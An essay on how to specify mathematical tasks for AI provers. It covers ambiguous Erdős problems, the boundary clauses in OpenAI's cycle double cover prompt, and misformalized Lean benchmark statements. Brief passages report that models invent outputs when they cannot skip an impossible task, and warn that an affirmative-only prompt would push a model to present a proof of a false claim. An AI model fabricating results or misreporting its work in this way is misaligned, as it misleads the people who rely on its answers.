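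It always is. Let $x$ be the next power in the list. The powers of $d_i$ used so far add up to $(d_i^{e_i} - 1)/(d_i - 1)$, where $d_i^{e_i}$ is the first power of $d_i$ not yet used. Since $x$ is the smallest unused power, $d_i^{e_i}$ is at least $x$, and the total so far is

$$\sum_i \frac{d_i^{e_i}-1}{d_i-1} \;\ge\; (x-1)\sum_i \frac{1}{d_i-1} \;\ge\; x-1.$$

So $x$ is at most 1 more than the total, and every positive integer can be reached.

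If the powers start at $d$ instead, the total drops by 1 for each base, and the argument falls short by that amount. The bases 3, 4 and 7 can no longer produce 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. It is much harder to determine whether such gaps eventually stop, and Google DeepMind's page lists no solver for that question.

The word "finite" is also load-bearing in this problem, though it is easy to overlook. According to the page, Carl Pomerance observed that if a finite list of bases reaches every large integer, the fractions must add up to at least 1, so the condition on the fractions is necessary. It is not necessary with infinitely many bases, because a construction by Melfi reaches every large integer with fractions whose sum can be made arbitrarily small.

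News of Aristotle's proof reached a chat forum for users of the proof assistant Lean within a day, in the thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm the statement. Two and a half hours later, Bloom wrote there that the proof was correct, but that it solved the easier of two versions and did not appear to address the harder one. He suggested, as "pure speculation", that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind in 1997 and miswritten it. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. In that case, the easy version may have been a sincere question.

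### A missing condition in problem 75

Problem 75 is the flawed problem about infinite graphs that Aletheia solved. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give joined points different colours. The problem is to find a graph whose chromatic number is $\aleph_1$, the smallest uncountable infinity, and which meets a condition on its finite pieces. For any $\epsilon > 0$, every piece with a large enough number $n$ of points must contain more than $n^{1-\epsilon}$ points with no lines between them.

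The flawed wording comes from a 1995 paper by Erdős. He had stated the problem correctly in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, and did so again in another 1995 paper. Feng and colleagues spell out the missing condition, which is that the whole graph may have only $\aleph_1$ points. They do so for a stronger version of the problem, in which the group must contain a fixed fraction of the $n$ points.

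A second model at Google DeepMind had solved the stronger version without that condition, after some human repair. Its graph has $2^{\aleph_1}$ points, which is more than $\aleph_1$, so the proof relied on having more points than the intended problem allows. Nothing in the wording suggested a flaw. Feng and colleagues contrast this with Problem 124, where the flaw was more obvious because the solution was trivial.

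Substitution alone would miss this error, because every word in the flawed statement has a settled meaning. An author can catch some omissions by asking what the task leaves open about each noun, such as how large the object may be, and then trying an extreme case. In problem 75, "graph" could mean a graph of any size or a graph with $\aleph_1$ points. Comparing the sources would also have revealed the error, since the site's entry cited all three papers.

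### Choosing a reading

People who set their own task can start from how they will use the answer. If they need a set to contain roughly half of the integers up to $n$ for every large $n$, they want lower density; if infinitely many $n$ are enough, they want upper density. Once they have written out the requirement this way, they may not need the word "density" at all.

When a task is inherited from someone else, the source may settle what a term means, but it can also mislead. If Erdős still used "density" as he and Niven had in 1946, the intended version of problem 741 is the lower one, which is the only one still open. But he wrote about 741 in the 1990s, nearly fifty years later, so the early definition is weak evidence of what he meant. Sources can also be wrong, as in problem 75, disagree with each other, as in 124, or be too vague to help. A note on problem 1112, which primereboot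 reproduces from Bloom's site, describes the stated problem as "a generous interpretation of a very ambiguous remark" and suggests calling it "inspired by" Erdős and Graham. That label is honest, because an editor had to fill in the missing meaning and a solution may answer only the editor's question.

An expert can often settle the matter faster. Bloom did so for problem 124 in a morning, but he knew both versions because he ran the site, and even he could only guess what Erdős had meant. Experts are also scarce, and an hour of their time is more useful before the agent starts, when it can still change the question, than afterwards, as happened with problem 75.

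When neither the source nor an expert settles the meaning, someone has to choose. Bloom's rule for FrontierMath Erdős was to keep to the spirit of the problem, which usually but not always led him to the hardest version. Adamczewski and Bloom note that problem 138 needed such a choice. It concerns the van der Waerden number $W(k)$, the smallest $N$ for which every two-colouring of the integers from 1 to $N$ contains $k$ equally spaced numbers of one colour. Bloom chose the claim that $W(k)^{1/k}$ grows without limit, which means $W(k)$ outgrows every exponential such as $2^k$ or $100^k$.

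This rule protects against false accepts but causes false rejects. Google DeepMind's agent had earlier resolved a variant of 138 that Erdős himself posed, and under Bloom's choice that result gets no credit. The rule also depends on an expert's judgement, because a newcomer can't tell which version keeps the spirit of the original.

An author also cannot apply it mechanically by picking the strongest claim. The strongest claim is the hardest to prove but the easiest to disprove, and FrontierMath Erdős accepts either a proof or a disproof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in the main test, one with a proof and the other with a disproof. A solver can also disprove a claim by disproving a weaker version of it, as Google DeepMind's agent did for problem 26 with a variant due to Gérald Tenenbaum.

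An author can also set each reading as a separate task instead of choosing one. FrontierMath Erdős does this for a problem that asks how many colours the plane needs if points exactly one unit apart must differ. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, unless it depends on the axioms of set theory, so the benchmark contains one conjecture for each number. With a budget of $300 per conjecture, this problem can cost $900 per model. For problem 741, separate statements made it possible to report exactly which readings the agent had settled, but the result was harder to put in a headline because only two of the three versions were solved.

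## Settling trivial, empty, duplicate and disconnected cases

Some objects can make a task impossible or trivial even after its author has picked one reading for every term. OpenAI's *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”* (July 2026) settles many such cases in advance. It is the full text OpenAI gave its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which answered with a proof of a conjecture that had been open for decades.

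The conjecture is that every finite graph without a bridge has a cycle double cover. A graph consists of vertices (points) joined by edges (lines), and a bridge is an edge whose removal increases the number of separate pieces, like the only road between two towns. A cycle is a route along the edges that returns to its start without repeating an edge or vertex on the way. In a cycle double cover, every edge lies in exactly two of the chosen cycles. A cube has one, because its six faces are cycles and each edge borders two faces.

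### Clauses that keep the claim true

The claim leaves out graphs with bridges because, as Johannes Carmesin explains in *The cycle double cover theorem*, a bridge never belongs to a cycle, so no collection of cycles covers it even once. For example, two vertices joined by a single edge form a graph with no cycle, so nothing can cover the edge.

A triangle contains only one cycle, and a double cover has to use it twice. If the cover had to be a set, it could contain that cycle only once, and the claim would be false. OpenAI therefore asked for a *multiset*, which may contain the same item several times. Excluding the triangle would not make the claim true for sets, because other graphs fail too. Carmesin's example is the bowtie, two triangles that share one vertex, whose only double cover uses each triangle twice.

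A specialist could easily miss this, because most work on the conjecture deals with cubic graphs, in which every vertex has three edges. *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (Hušek and Šámal, 2026) points out that cubic graphs never need the same cycle twice. A cycle through a vertex uses two of its three edges. If the cover contains that cycle twice, those two edges have already been covered twice, and no other cycle can reach the third edge without using one of them again.

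The next test graph has two vertices and two parallel edges between them. It has no bridge, since deleting one edge leaves the other. Its only possible cycle goes out along one edge and back along the other. A reader who expects a cycle to have at least three vertices will find no cycle here and take the graph for a counterexample. OpenAI's definition already counts the two parallel edges as a cycle, but the statement also mentions this case explicitly.

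OpenAI could have banned parallel edges instead, without making the problem easier. Putting a new vertex in the middle of each parallel edge produces a graph with no parallel edges, and any double cover of the new graph gives a double cover of the original.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* describes the conjecture as asking for "a set of cycles in any network of vertices and edges". That is good enough for a news reader, but it would be false as a specification. A network with a single edge has no cycles, and a triangle has only one, which must be used twice even though a set can't contain repeats.

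### Clauses that keep it difficult

A cycle may not use an edge twice, and without that rule the conjecture is easy to prove. On a single edge, walking across and back covers the edge exactly twice. Every connected graph, even one with bridges, has a similar walk. If each edge is replaced with two copies, every vertex has an even number of edges, so by a theorem of Euler some round trip uses each copy once, and therefore each original edge twice. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* calls a cycle "just a loop within a graph that ends where it started", and under that definition such a walk is a valid answer.

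People who write formal mathematics make related mistakes. In a 2024 discussion in the Lean community's chat archive, someone drafted a definition that required every walk from a vertex back to itself to be a cycle. Mitchell Lee replied that no graph with an edge could satisfy it, because one can always walk along the edge and back.

A closed walk that never repeats an edge causes no trouble, even if it passes through a vertex twice, because it can be split into cycles. On the bowtie, for example, a figure of eight passes through the middle vertex twice, and cutting it there gives the two triangles. An answer built from such walks is therefore easily turned into a proper cover. Souza (2012), in *A Constructive Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, stated the problem for "edge-simple cycles", which seems to mean walks of this kind. He later withdrew the paper because of an unrelated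 flaw in a lemma.

"Exactly two" is just as important. With "at least two", one could choose a cycle through each edge and use that cycle twice. Such a cycle always exists because deleting an edge that isn't a bridge leaves its two ends connected.

Even "exactly four" is much easier to prove than "exactly two". OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* starts from a result that Jaeger and Kilpatrick proved independently in the 1970s. In any graph without bridges, every edge can be labelled with a three-digit binary number other than 000 so that, at each vertex, each digit is 1 on an even number of edges. For each of the seven ways to choose one or more of the three digit positions, collect the edges whose labels have an odd number of 1s in those positions. Every vertex has an even number of the collected edges, so they split into cycles. Every label has an odd number of 1s for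 exactly four of the seven choices; 110, for example, does so for the first digit, the second, the first and third together, and the second and third together. All the cycles combined therefore cover every edge exactly four times, but getting from four to two took another fifty years.

### Clauses that only block an objection

A single vertex with no edges has no bridge, so the conjecture applies to it. The empty collection of cycles is a double cover because there are no edges to cover. Someone who required a cover to contain at least one cycle could call this graph a counterexample, but would learn nothing about cycles. OpenAI's definition already allowed an empty multiset, so the sentence that gives the edgeless graph an empty cover only prevents a dispute over the definition.

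The clause that permits disconnected graphs doesn't make the problem harder either. A cover of a graph in several pieces, such as two separate triangles, consists of a cover of each piece, so a proof for connected graphs is enough.

Disconnected graphs complicate the definition of a bridge. Suppose an author defines a bridge as an edge whose removal leaves the graph disconnected. Two separate triangles are already disconnected, so all six edges count as bridges, and the conjecture no longer covers this graph. The conjecture remains true and equally hard, because the definition excludes only disconnected graphs. But Souza's version also states that a graph with a double cover has no bridge. The two triangles have a double cover, so this definition would make that statement false.

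OpenAI also excluded loops, which are edges that start and end at the same vertex. Oum (2026), in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*, allows them and handles them briefly by removing each loop, covering the rest of the graph, and using the loop twice as a cycle of its own.

OpenAI's statement also specifies that the cycles need not be induced or edge-disjoint. Neither restriction is part of the definition, and adding either would make the claim false. Edge-disjoint cycles share no edges, so no edge could lie in two different cycles. An induced cycle has no extra edge joining two of its vertices, and requiring this fails for two triangles that share an edge. The usual cover consists of both triangles and the outer four-sided cycle, which is not induced because the shared edge joins two of its vertices. With only the triangles available, each would have to appear twice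 to cover its outer edges twice, and the shared edge would then lie in four cycles.

### Results that do not count

After its definitions, OpenAI restated the claim the model had to prove, this time ruling out added assumptions "such as cubicity, planarity, connectivity, or higher edge-connectivity". Assuming planarity or high edge-connectivity would have made the task much easier. A planar graph can be drawn on paper without crossings, and its faces supply the cycles, as with the cube. A graph has high edge-connectivity if disconnecting it requires deleting many edges. If it requires deleting at least four, results that Oum reviews make it possible to label each edge with two binary digits instead of three, again with no edge labeled all zeros. The edges whose first digit is 1, those whose second digit is 1, and those whose digits differ then form three collections. Every edge, whether labeled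 01, 10 or 11, belongs to exactly two of them, which gives a double cover.

The other two assumptions, that the graph is cubic and connected, would not have changed the difficulty, because the general case follows from connected cubic graphs by standard steps. A model that kept these assumptions would still have had to supply or cite those steps.

OpenAI then listed results that would not count:

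- proofs for special classes of graphs
- covers in which some edges lie in more or fewer than two cycles
- variants that limit the length of the cycles or prescribe some of them
- reductions to another unproved conjecture
- computer checks up to a fixed size
- proposed counterexamples without a full proof that no cover exists

Mathematicians had already produced several results of these kinds. OpenAI's paper mentions proofs for planar graphs, for cubic graphs whose edges can be coloured with three colours so that no two edges of the same colour meet at a vertex, and for graphs that do not contain a certain ten-vertex pattern, the Petersen graph. Oum describes a reduction to the strong embedding conjecture, which implies the cycle double cover conjecture but is still open.

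A list like this can lead a checker to reject a valid proof. The published proof argues directly only about loopless cubic graphs, a special class, and cites Jaeger for the step to all graphs, so a checker who applied the first item strictly would reject it. OpenAI avoided this by rejecting partial progress "unless it implies exactly the resolution above". A proof for cubic graphs meets that condition because of Jaeger's step, while a proof for planar graphs does not. Such a list should include a condition of this kind, since the results it forbids are often legitimate steps towards the full result.

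### Telling the model that a proof exists

OpenAI told the model to assume that a complete affirmative proof exists. It also forbade the model from answering that the conjecture was open or searching the web to check. The Decoder observes that this ruled out the model's most likely honest answer. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that most of the prompt is "scaffolding" to make the model put in enough effort.

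The assumption makes mistakes in the wording more harmful. If OpenAI had written "set" instead of "multiset", a careful model would have noticed almost at once that the triangle is a counterexample. But the prompt allowed it to return only with an affirmative proof, so it would have had to disobey or present a proof of a false claim. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models invented far fewer summaries when they were allowed to skip an impossible task. OpenAI gave no such option and relied on thorough checking. An author who copies this approach should first test the claim on the smallest objects it covers, and should remember that the conjecture itself might have been false, because nobody had published a proof when OpenAI wrote the prompt.

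Two instructions in the prompt conflict. OpenAI asked the model to report the strongest result it had rigorously proved and the remaining gap if no proof survived, but later forbade it to return any partial result. The conflict had no visible effect because the model found a proof, but a model that failed could not have obeyed both instructions.

OpenAI also required the model to work for at least eight hours before returning. According to The Decoder, it took just under an hour. "Hours" may be a load-bearing term, since OpenAI let the model run up to 64 agents at once, which together accumulate eight hours of work in seven and a half minutes. But "hours" ordinarily means elapsed time, and on that reading the model broke the rule. OpenAI presented the proof anyway, which was sensible because the eight hours were only a proxy for effort and a finished proof is better evidence.

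### What the adversarial agents had to check

OpenAI required some of the agents to attack every candidate proof and gave them seven things to look for. Four come from the small graphs: edges that don't lie in exactly two cycles, walks that repeat edges but are treated as cycles, pairs of parallel edges, and disconnected graphs. (OpenAI calls the walks "repeated-edge closed trails", although a trail usually means a walk that repeats no edge.) The other three are cut vertices (vertices whose removal disconnects the graph, like the middle of the bowtie), bridges that a reduction creates, and circular arguments that assume an equivalent of the conjecture.

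These problems tend to arise in the middle of a proof. A common way to simplify a graph is to pick a vertex with many edges, remove two of them, and join their far ends with a new edge. Call the middle of the bowtie $c$ and its triangles $abc$ and $cpq$. Replacing the edges $ca$ and $cp$ with a new edge $ap$ gives a single five-sided cycle, and using it twice covers the simplified graph. Rerouting $ap$ through $c$ restores the bowtie, but the resulting path passes through $c$ twice, so it is no longer a cycle. This is the harmless kind of error, since the path splits into the two triangles, but a complete proof has to mention the split, and Oum's does.

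The same method can also fail completely. If we add an edge $ap$ to the bowtie and this time replace $ca$ and $cb$ with a second edge between $a$ and $b$, then $ap$ becomes the only connection between the pair $a$, $b$ and the triangle $cpq$. The original graph had no bridge, but $ap$ is a bridge in the simplified one, so the simplified graph has no double cover and the argument stops. Oum relies on a lemma by Herbert Fleischner that, under suitable conditions, at least one of two possible replacements is safe.

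### The proof and its conventions

The proof replaces each edge's three-digit label with a pair of three-digit numbers that must add up to it, adding digit by digit without carrying (so 001 + 011 = 010). At each vertex, every number must appear on exactly two edges or none. The edges that carry a given number then form cycles, and each edge lies in exactly two cycles because it carries two numbers.

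The smallest example has two vertices and three parallel edges, with the labels 001, 010 and 011. Suitable pairs are {000, 001}, {001, 011} and {000, 011}. The number 000 appears on the first and third edges, 001 on the first and second, and 011 on the second and third. The cover therefore consists of three cycles of two parallel edges each. The graph has no cycles with more than two edges, so it is another counterexample if two parallel edges don't count as a cycle.

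Finding suitable pairs around one vertex is always easy, but each edge must get the same pair at both ends, which is harder. OpenAI's paper expresses this as a system of linear equations, with one unknown number for each vertex and one unknown digit for each edge. Geelen (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, simply explains the last step, which is to show that the system has a solution. If it had none, some of its equations would add up to 0 = 1. But the sum counts certain edges once at each end, so it is even, which in this arithmetic means 0.

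The paper is far less explicit about boundary cases than the prompt. It allows parallel edges, counts two of them as a cycle and requires a multiset, but it does not mention edgeless or disconnected graphs. It links to Wikipedia instead of defining a bridge. Mathematicians can fill these gaps themselves, and those who rewrote the proof chose other conventions.

| Text | Graphs | Members of the cover |
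|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, prompt | Parallel edges but no loops | A multiset of cycles |
| OpenAI, paper | Parallel edges; the theorem does not mention loops | A multiset of cycles |
| Oum | Parallel edges and loops | A list of cycles |
| Hušek and Šámal | Cubic, usually without parallel edges or loops | An ordered list of even subgraphs, some of which may be empty |

An even subgraph is a set of edges in which every vertex has an even number of edges. It can consist of several cycles or none. Since every even subgraph splits into cycles, a graph has a cover by even subgraphs exactly when it has a cover by cycles.

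Hušek and Šámal warn that the number of covers depends on whether one counts covers by cycles or by even subgraphs. Two separate triangles have only one cover by cycles, which uses each triangle twice. They have three covers by non-empty even subgraphs, because the union of the two triangles can appear twice, once or never. If empty subgraphs are also allowed, a cover can include any number of them, so the number of covers is infinite unless the length of the list is fixed.

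Scientific American reported that the proof covers any suitable graph with "no more than eight well-chosen loops", but Oum states the result in terms of eight even subgraphs. The version with loops fails for a graph made of five disconnected triangles, because each triangle has to appear twice, for a total of ten loops.

### How mathematicians have assessed it

Thomas Bloom, quoted in The Decoder, said the proof was "short, elementary, and could have been discovered in the 1980s". He criticized how credit was given, tracing the proof's main ideas back at least to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger that OpenAI's paper doesn't cite. He also suspected that a human might have tried the obvious labelling, seen it fail and given up.

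When The Decoder wrote its article, full verification was still pending. Carmesin has since said that "yes, the proof is correct". He reports several independent formalisations in the proof assistant Lean: one of the core argument by Krystal Guo, one by himself with Vaibhav Bajpai and Utku Okur, and one by OpenAI. Hušek and Šámal noted in July 2026 that no refereed journal had published the proof, but they built new results on it. Geelen and Oum wrote out complete versions of their own, and Kintali (2026) stated the result for every finite bridgeless multigraph (a multigraph may have parallel edges).

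None of them suggests that the model proved an easier statement than the conjecture. The one historical correction concerns the conjecture's age. Most reports called it fifty years old, but *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) puts its age at eighty years or more. In a 1987 letter, the mathematician W. T. Tutte recalled that the conjecture was common in conversation long before anyone published it.

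The effect of the careful wording is unknown because OpenAI published one prompt and one proof, and neither document describes a run with a shorter statement. Bloom says that companies try many open problems and report only the successes, so equally careful prompts may also have failed.

### Include, exclude or treat separately

An author can include a boundary case, exclude it, or treat it separately. OpenAI included the edgeless graph and excluded loops. Oum gives an example of separate treatment. Bondy conjectured that cubic graphs with $n$ vertices, under a few further conditions, have a double cover of at most $n/2$ cycles, except for the graph in which four vertices are all joined to one another. That graph has six edges, and a double cover must include each edge twice, for a total of twelve. The $n/2$ limit would allow only two cycles, which have at most four edges each and so contribute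 at most eight. Bondy's conjecture, which now follows from the new theorem and an earlier result, would therefore be false without the exception.

Mathematicians usually choose the convention that lets their general theorems stand without exceptions. The number 1 is the standard example. It has no divisors except 1 and itself, so it could be counted as a prime. PrimePages' *Why is the number one not prime?* explains that 1 is excluded because primes are meant to be the unique building blocks of the whole numbers. The Math Doctors' *Prime Numbers* gives the example of 4896, whose only prime factorisation is $2^5 \times 3^2 \times 17$. If 1 were a prime, the product could include any number of 1s, and the factorisation would no longer be unique.

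QEDcat's *On primes and Pluto* objects that this proves little, because the theorem could simply refer to "primes greater than 1". I agree that the convention saves a few words in many theorems but that no theorem depends on it. History supports the objection. *What is the smallest prime?* (Caldwell and Xiong, 2012) reports that the first prime was 1, 2 or 3 for different mathematicians, and that some did not begin the positive integers with 1. Scientific American's *Why Isn't 1 a Prime Number?* reports that G. H. Hardy listed 1 as a prime in his textbook until 1933 and changed the definition in 1938. It also reports that the choice made little difference to the most popular questions of the nineteenth century. A specification can therefore use either convention, as long as it states which one.

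Mathematicians have not settled whether the null graph, which has no vertices, should count as a graph. Frank Harary and Ronald Read's 1974 paper *Is the null-graph a pointless concept?* surveys the literature and gives arguments for and against admitting it, but reaches no conclusion, according to the abstract quoted in Wiener (1986), *The Null-Graph*. The online encyclopedia MathWorld reports that Brendan McKay would rather exclude it because it forces exceptions into theorems. One such theorem is Euler's formula, by which vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2 for a connected graph drawn on a sphere without crossings. The null graph has no vertices, no edges and one face, the whole sphere, so the result is 1.

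It often helps to decide about one property at a time. Every graph splits into connected pieces in exactly one way. This stays true only if the null graph doesn't count as connected. Otherwise one could add any number of null pieces, just as one could add 1s to a prime factorisation if 1 were prime. The null graph can still be a graph, as 1 is still a number. Similarly, the empty selection of edges is an even subgraph but not a cycle. OpenAI's task statement doesn't depend on any of this, because the null graph has no edges and the empty cover works for it either way.

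Whether to include a degenerate case can make the difference between a theorem and an open problem. Gluing a disc onto every cycle of a double cover produces a kind of surface. For the bowtie, this gives two spheres that touch at one point, which is not an ordinary surface. Carmesin includes the bowtie by allowing surfaces to touch at points, and his version is equivalent to the theorem. The strong embedding conjecture requires ordinary surfaces, so it excludes graphs with a cut vertex, including the bowtie. Oum notes that this conjecture has now been settled for cubic graphs but not in general.

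A convention that suits a whole theory can still be wrong for a particular task. Before excluding a case, an author should check whether it follows from the others, as disconnected graphs do here, or contains the part that nobody can solve. Snarks, for example, are cubic graphs whose edges cannot take three colours in the way described above. An author who had harmlessly limited the task to cubic graphs might also leave out snarks as oddities. But OpenAI's paper cites Jaeger for the fact that a smallest counterexample to the conjecture would have to be a snark, and Szekeres had already proved the claim for the remaining cubic graphs.

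## Degenerate values in machine-checked statements

An author who writes a task as a formal statement inherits conventions that other people chose. In Lean, the proof assistant used for FrontierMath Erdős and Google DeepMind's collection of problems, most of these conventions come from Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems. They suit people developing general theory, but some would surprise anyone who reads a statement as ordinary mathematics.

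### What Lean certifies

A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches the informal problem. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the problem it was meant to express is called a *misformalization*, and it can still have a valid proof.

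A correct answer can still miss the intended question, as most of Aletheia's correct answers to the Erdős problems did. In February 2026 Joseph Myers wrote in the Lean community's chat that AI systems could help separate flawed answers from correct ones by formalizing their own work, but that formalizing would do less to show whether they had proved anything interesting. A system that has misread a question will probably carry the misreading into its formal statement, so someone else should settle that statement first.

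### Default values

Division in Lean is a function of two numbers, and a function has to return something for every input of the right type. Mathlib makes division by zero return 0, because requiring a proof that the divisor isn't zero for every fraction would be cumbersome. This causes no contradiction. Multiplying both sides of 1/0 = 0 by 0 doesn't prove that 1 = 0, because the theorem that cancels a divisor applies only to nonzero divisors.

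The defaults can still change whether a claim is true:

| Expression | Value in Lean | Effect on a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1/0, real numbers | 0 | "Some number has the reciprocal 0" becomes true |
| 0 − 1, natural numbers | 0 | "n − 1 < n for every n" becomes false, at n = 0 |
| 1/2, natural numbers | 0 | "1/2 is greater than 0" becomes false |
| √−1, real numbers | 0 | "√x = 0 has exactly one solution" becomes false |
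| Size of an infinite set, by the function `Set.ncard` | 0 | "There are fewer than five even numbers" becomes true |
| Set of divisors of 0 | Empty | "Every natural number is one of its own divisors" becomes false, at 0 |

Natural numbers in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and dividing one by another rounds down. Among the problems that Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce, one is to find the smallest whole number $n$ with $1/2 < n/9$. The answer is 5, but with natural numbers $1/2$ is 0 and $n/9$ stays at 0 until $n$ reaches 9, so the formal answer is 9.

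Another problem gives a quantity $P = t^2 - 12t + 180$ for the days $t = 1$ to 6 and asks when $P$ is 160. The answer is day 2, when $P$ is 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. In Lean's natural numbers, subtraction gives 0 when the result would be negative, so 4 − 24 is 0 and $P$ is 180 on day 2, as it is on every other day. The formal statement that $P$ is 160 exactly when $t$ is 2 is therefore false.

Cut-off subtraction can reverse a result. A third problem compares the set $M$ of numbers $a^2 + 1$ with the set $N$ of numbers $b^2 - 4b + 5$, where $a$ and $b$ are positive whole numbers. $M$ starts 2, 5, 10, 17. Since $b^2 - 4b + 5 = (b-2)^2 + 1$, $N$ contains all of $M$ and also 1, so $M$ lies strictly inside $N$. With cut-off subtraction, $b = 1$, 2, 3 and 4 all give 5, and later values give 10, 17 and so on. $N$ no longer contains 1 or 2, so it lies strictly inside $M$. Declaring the numbers as integers,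 which can be negative, fixes this problem and the one about days.

The default size of an infinite set matters most for upper bounds. If a task asks for a proof that an equation has at most ten solutions, and the task's author counts them with `Set.ncard`, an equation with infinitely many solutions passes, because `Set.ncard` returns 0 for an infinite set. An exact positive count is safe. For example, Ammanamanchi and colleagues reproduce a formal version of a 2007 Putnam problem, which says that the number of certain pairs of polynomials is $2^{n+1}$. An infinite set could not satisfy this, because $2^{n+1}$ is never 0. For an upper bound, the author can also require the set to be finite, or use a Mathlib counting function that returns infinity for infinite sets.

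### Hypotheses that nothing satisfies

The hypotheses of a theorem are the conditions it assumes. If no object meets them all, the theorem is vacuously true, whatever its conclusion is.

A problem from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period $N$. For example, the word aabaabaab... has minimal period 3. The dataset CombiBench expressed "minimal" by saying that no number smaller than $N$ is a period of the word. But 0 is smaller than $N$, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period of every word. No word met the hypotheses, so the statement was vacuously true and could be proved without solving the difficult problem. CombiBench has since corrected the statement by considering only periods greater than 0.

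In another case the fault comes from a default. A problem in the dataset FormalMath supposes that a sequence satisfies

$$\sum_{d \mid n} a_d = 2^n$$

for every positive $n$, where the sum runs over the divisors of $n$, and asks for a proof that $n$ always divides $a_n$. The sequence starts 2, 2, 6, 12. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the formal version because it fails to exclude $n = 0$, and the consequence is worse than it sounds. Mathlib gives 0 no divisors, so the sum at $n = 0$ is 0, while $2^0$ is 1. No sequence satisfies the hypothesis, and a reasonable competition problem has turned into a statement about nothing.

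Two sensible conditions can also contradict each other. One formal statement requires the numbers $a_0, \dots, a_n$ to increase strictly, but also requires the last to equal the first because the original problem arranges its numbers in a circle. These conditions can't both hold when there are two or more numbers. The original problem has $n$ increasing numbers and uses $a_{n+1}$ as another name for $a_1$, so the formal statement should have left the repeated term out of the increasing sequence.

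### Quantifiers that admit the empty set

A claim about "every set" or "some set" includes the empty set unless the author excludes it. Problem 1159 in FrontierMath Erdős concerns finite projective planes, which are finite systems of points and lines where any two points lie on exactly one common line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. The goal is to find a constant $C$ such that each of these planes has a set of points that meets every line in at least 1 and at most $C$ points. Without "at least 1", the empty set would solve the problem, because it meets every line in 0 points.

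Including the empty set by mistake is sometimes harmless. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) includes a conjecture about how many non-empty subsets of the numbers 1 to $n$ have a whole-number average. If an author dropped "non-empty" and computed the average by division, the empty set would have average 0/0 = 0, a whole number, and every count would go up by one. The conjecture concerns the approximate size of the count for large $n$, so the extra one would not affect whether it is true.

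Excluding the empty set can also be a mistake. An exercise in Walter Rudin's analysis textbook states that every closed set in a certain kind of space is the union of a "possibly empty" perfect set and a set that is at most countable. A perfect set is closed and has no isolated points. A single point on the number line is a closed set, and its only non-empty subset is the point itself, which is isolated. The perfect set must therefore be empty in this case, and a formalizer who required it to be non-empty would make the exercise false.

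### Which way a missing condition cuts

Ammanamanchi and colleagues distinguish specification errors, which leave something out, from formalization errors, which get something wrong. They say an omission typically makes a statement easier to prove. The effect depends on what the missing condition applied to.

Leaving out a condition that restricts what the solver is given makes the task harder or impossible. In a problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points is marked in red, and the solver must prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. CombiBench's first version of the problem omitted the condition that the 997 points are distinct. They could then all be the same point, which would give only one red point, so the statement was false.

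Leaving out a condition makes the task easier if the condition restricted what the solver must supply. An exercise in ProofNet, a dataset of textbook problems, requires a proof that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow $p$-subgroup for some prime $p$ dividing 312. The formal version omits the requirement that $p$ be prime, so a solver can choose $p = 1$ and use the subgroup that contains only the identity element, which is normal in every group. Dropping part of the conclusion also makes the task easier. A 1983 Olympiad problem requires a proof of an inequality and the cases of equality, but several versions of the dataset miniF2F require only the inequality.

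Even a specialist can misjudge whether a condition matters. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example of a missing hypothesis is a textbook exercise about a linear map $T$ from a vector space $V$. The exercise is to show that $V$ has a subspace $U$ that shares only the zero vector with the null space of $T$ and whose image under $T$ is the whole range of $T$. The textbook assumes that $V$ is finite-dimensional. The formal version omits this assumption, which makes it slightly more general, and it is still true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the result needs the assumption, but by the axiom of choice, which Lean's standard axioms include, every subspace has a complement, and a complement of the null space will serve as $U$.

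### An audit of five datasets

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used sets of Lean problems. Other groups have copied, translated or corrected several of them, so the audit covers 13 versions with 10,318 statements in total. Programs looked for risky patterns, such as a subtraction of natural numbers. When a program found one, it tried to prove from the problem's hypotheses that the bad case could not arise, and reported the pattern only if it could not prove this.

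| Dataset | Subject | Statements | Findings | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full version | School olympiad to undergraduate | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| FormalMath, short version | Same | 425 | 213 | 6 |
| ProverBench | Textbook and competition problems | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, two versions | Undergraduate textbooks | 371 each | 67 to 82 | 1 to 5 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | Olympiad-level problems | 244 to 488 | 37 to 193 | 0 to 13 |
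| CombiBench | Combinatorics | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The largest classes among the 4,833 findings are possible division by zero (1,518), cut-off subtraction (796), functions such as the square root applied outside their usual range (540) and integer division that drops a remainder (538). Another 199 findings concern axioms, which a problem file asserts without proof, and in 79 cases the program found a counterexample.

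Most of these are warnings, which may be harmless. In a sample of 55 warnings from ProverBench that Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled by hand, 42 pointed to a real gap and 13 to a case that the problem had already excluded in a form the program couldn't recognise. The 398 findings in the "Proven" column are more reliable because a machine has certified each one. But half of them are findings about axioms, all of which come from ProverBench. In the full FormalMath, the proven findings affect at most 2.5% of the problems. All the totals can count the same faulty problem more than once, because a problem can appear in several versions.

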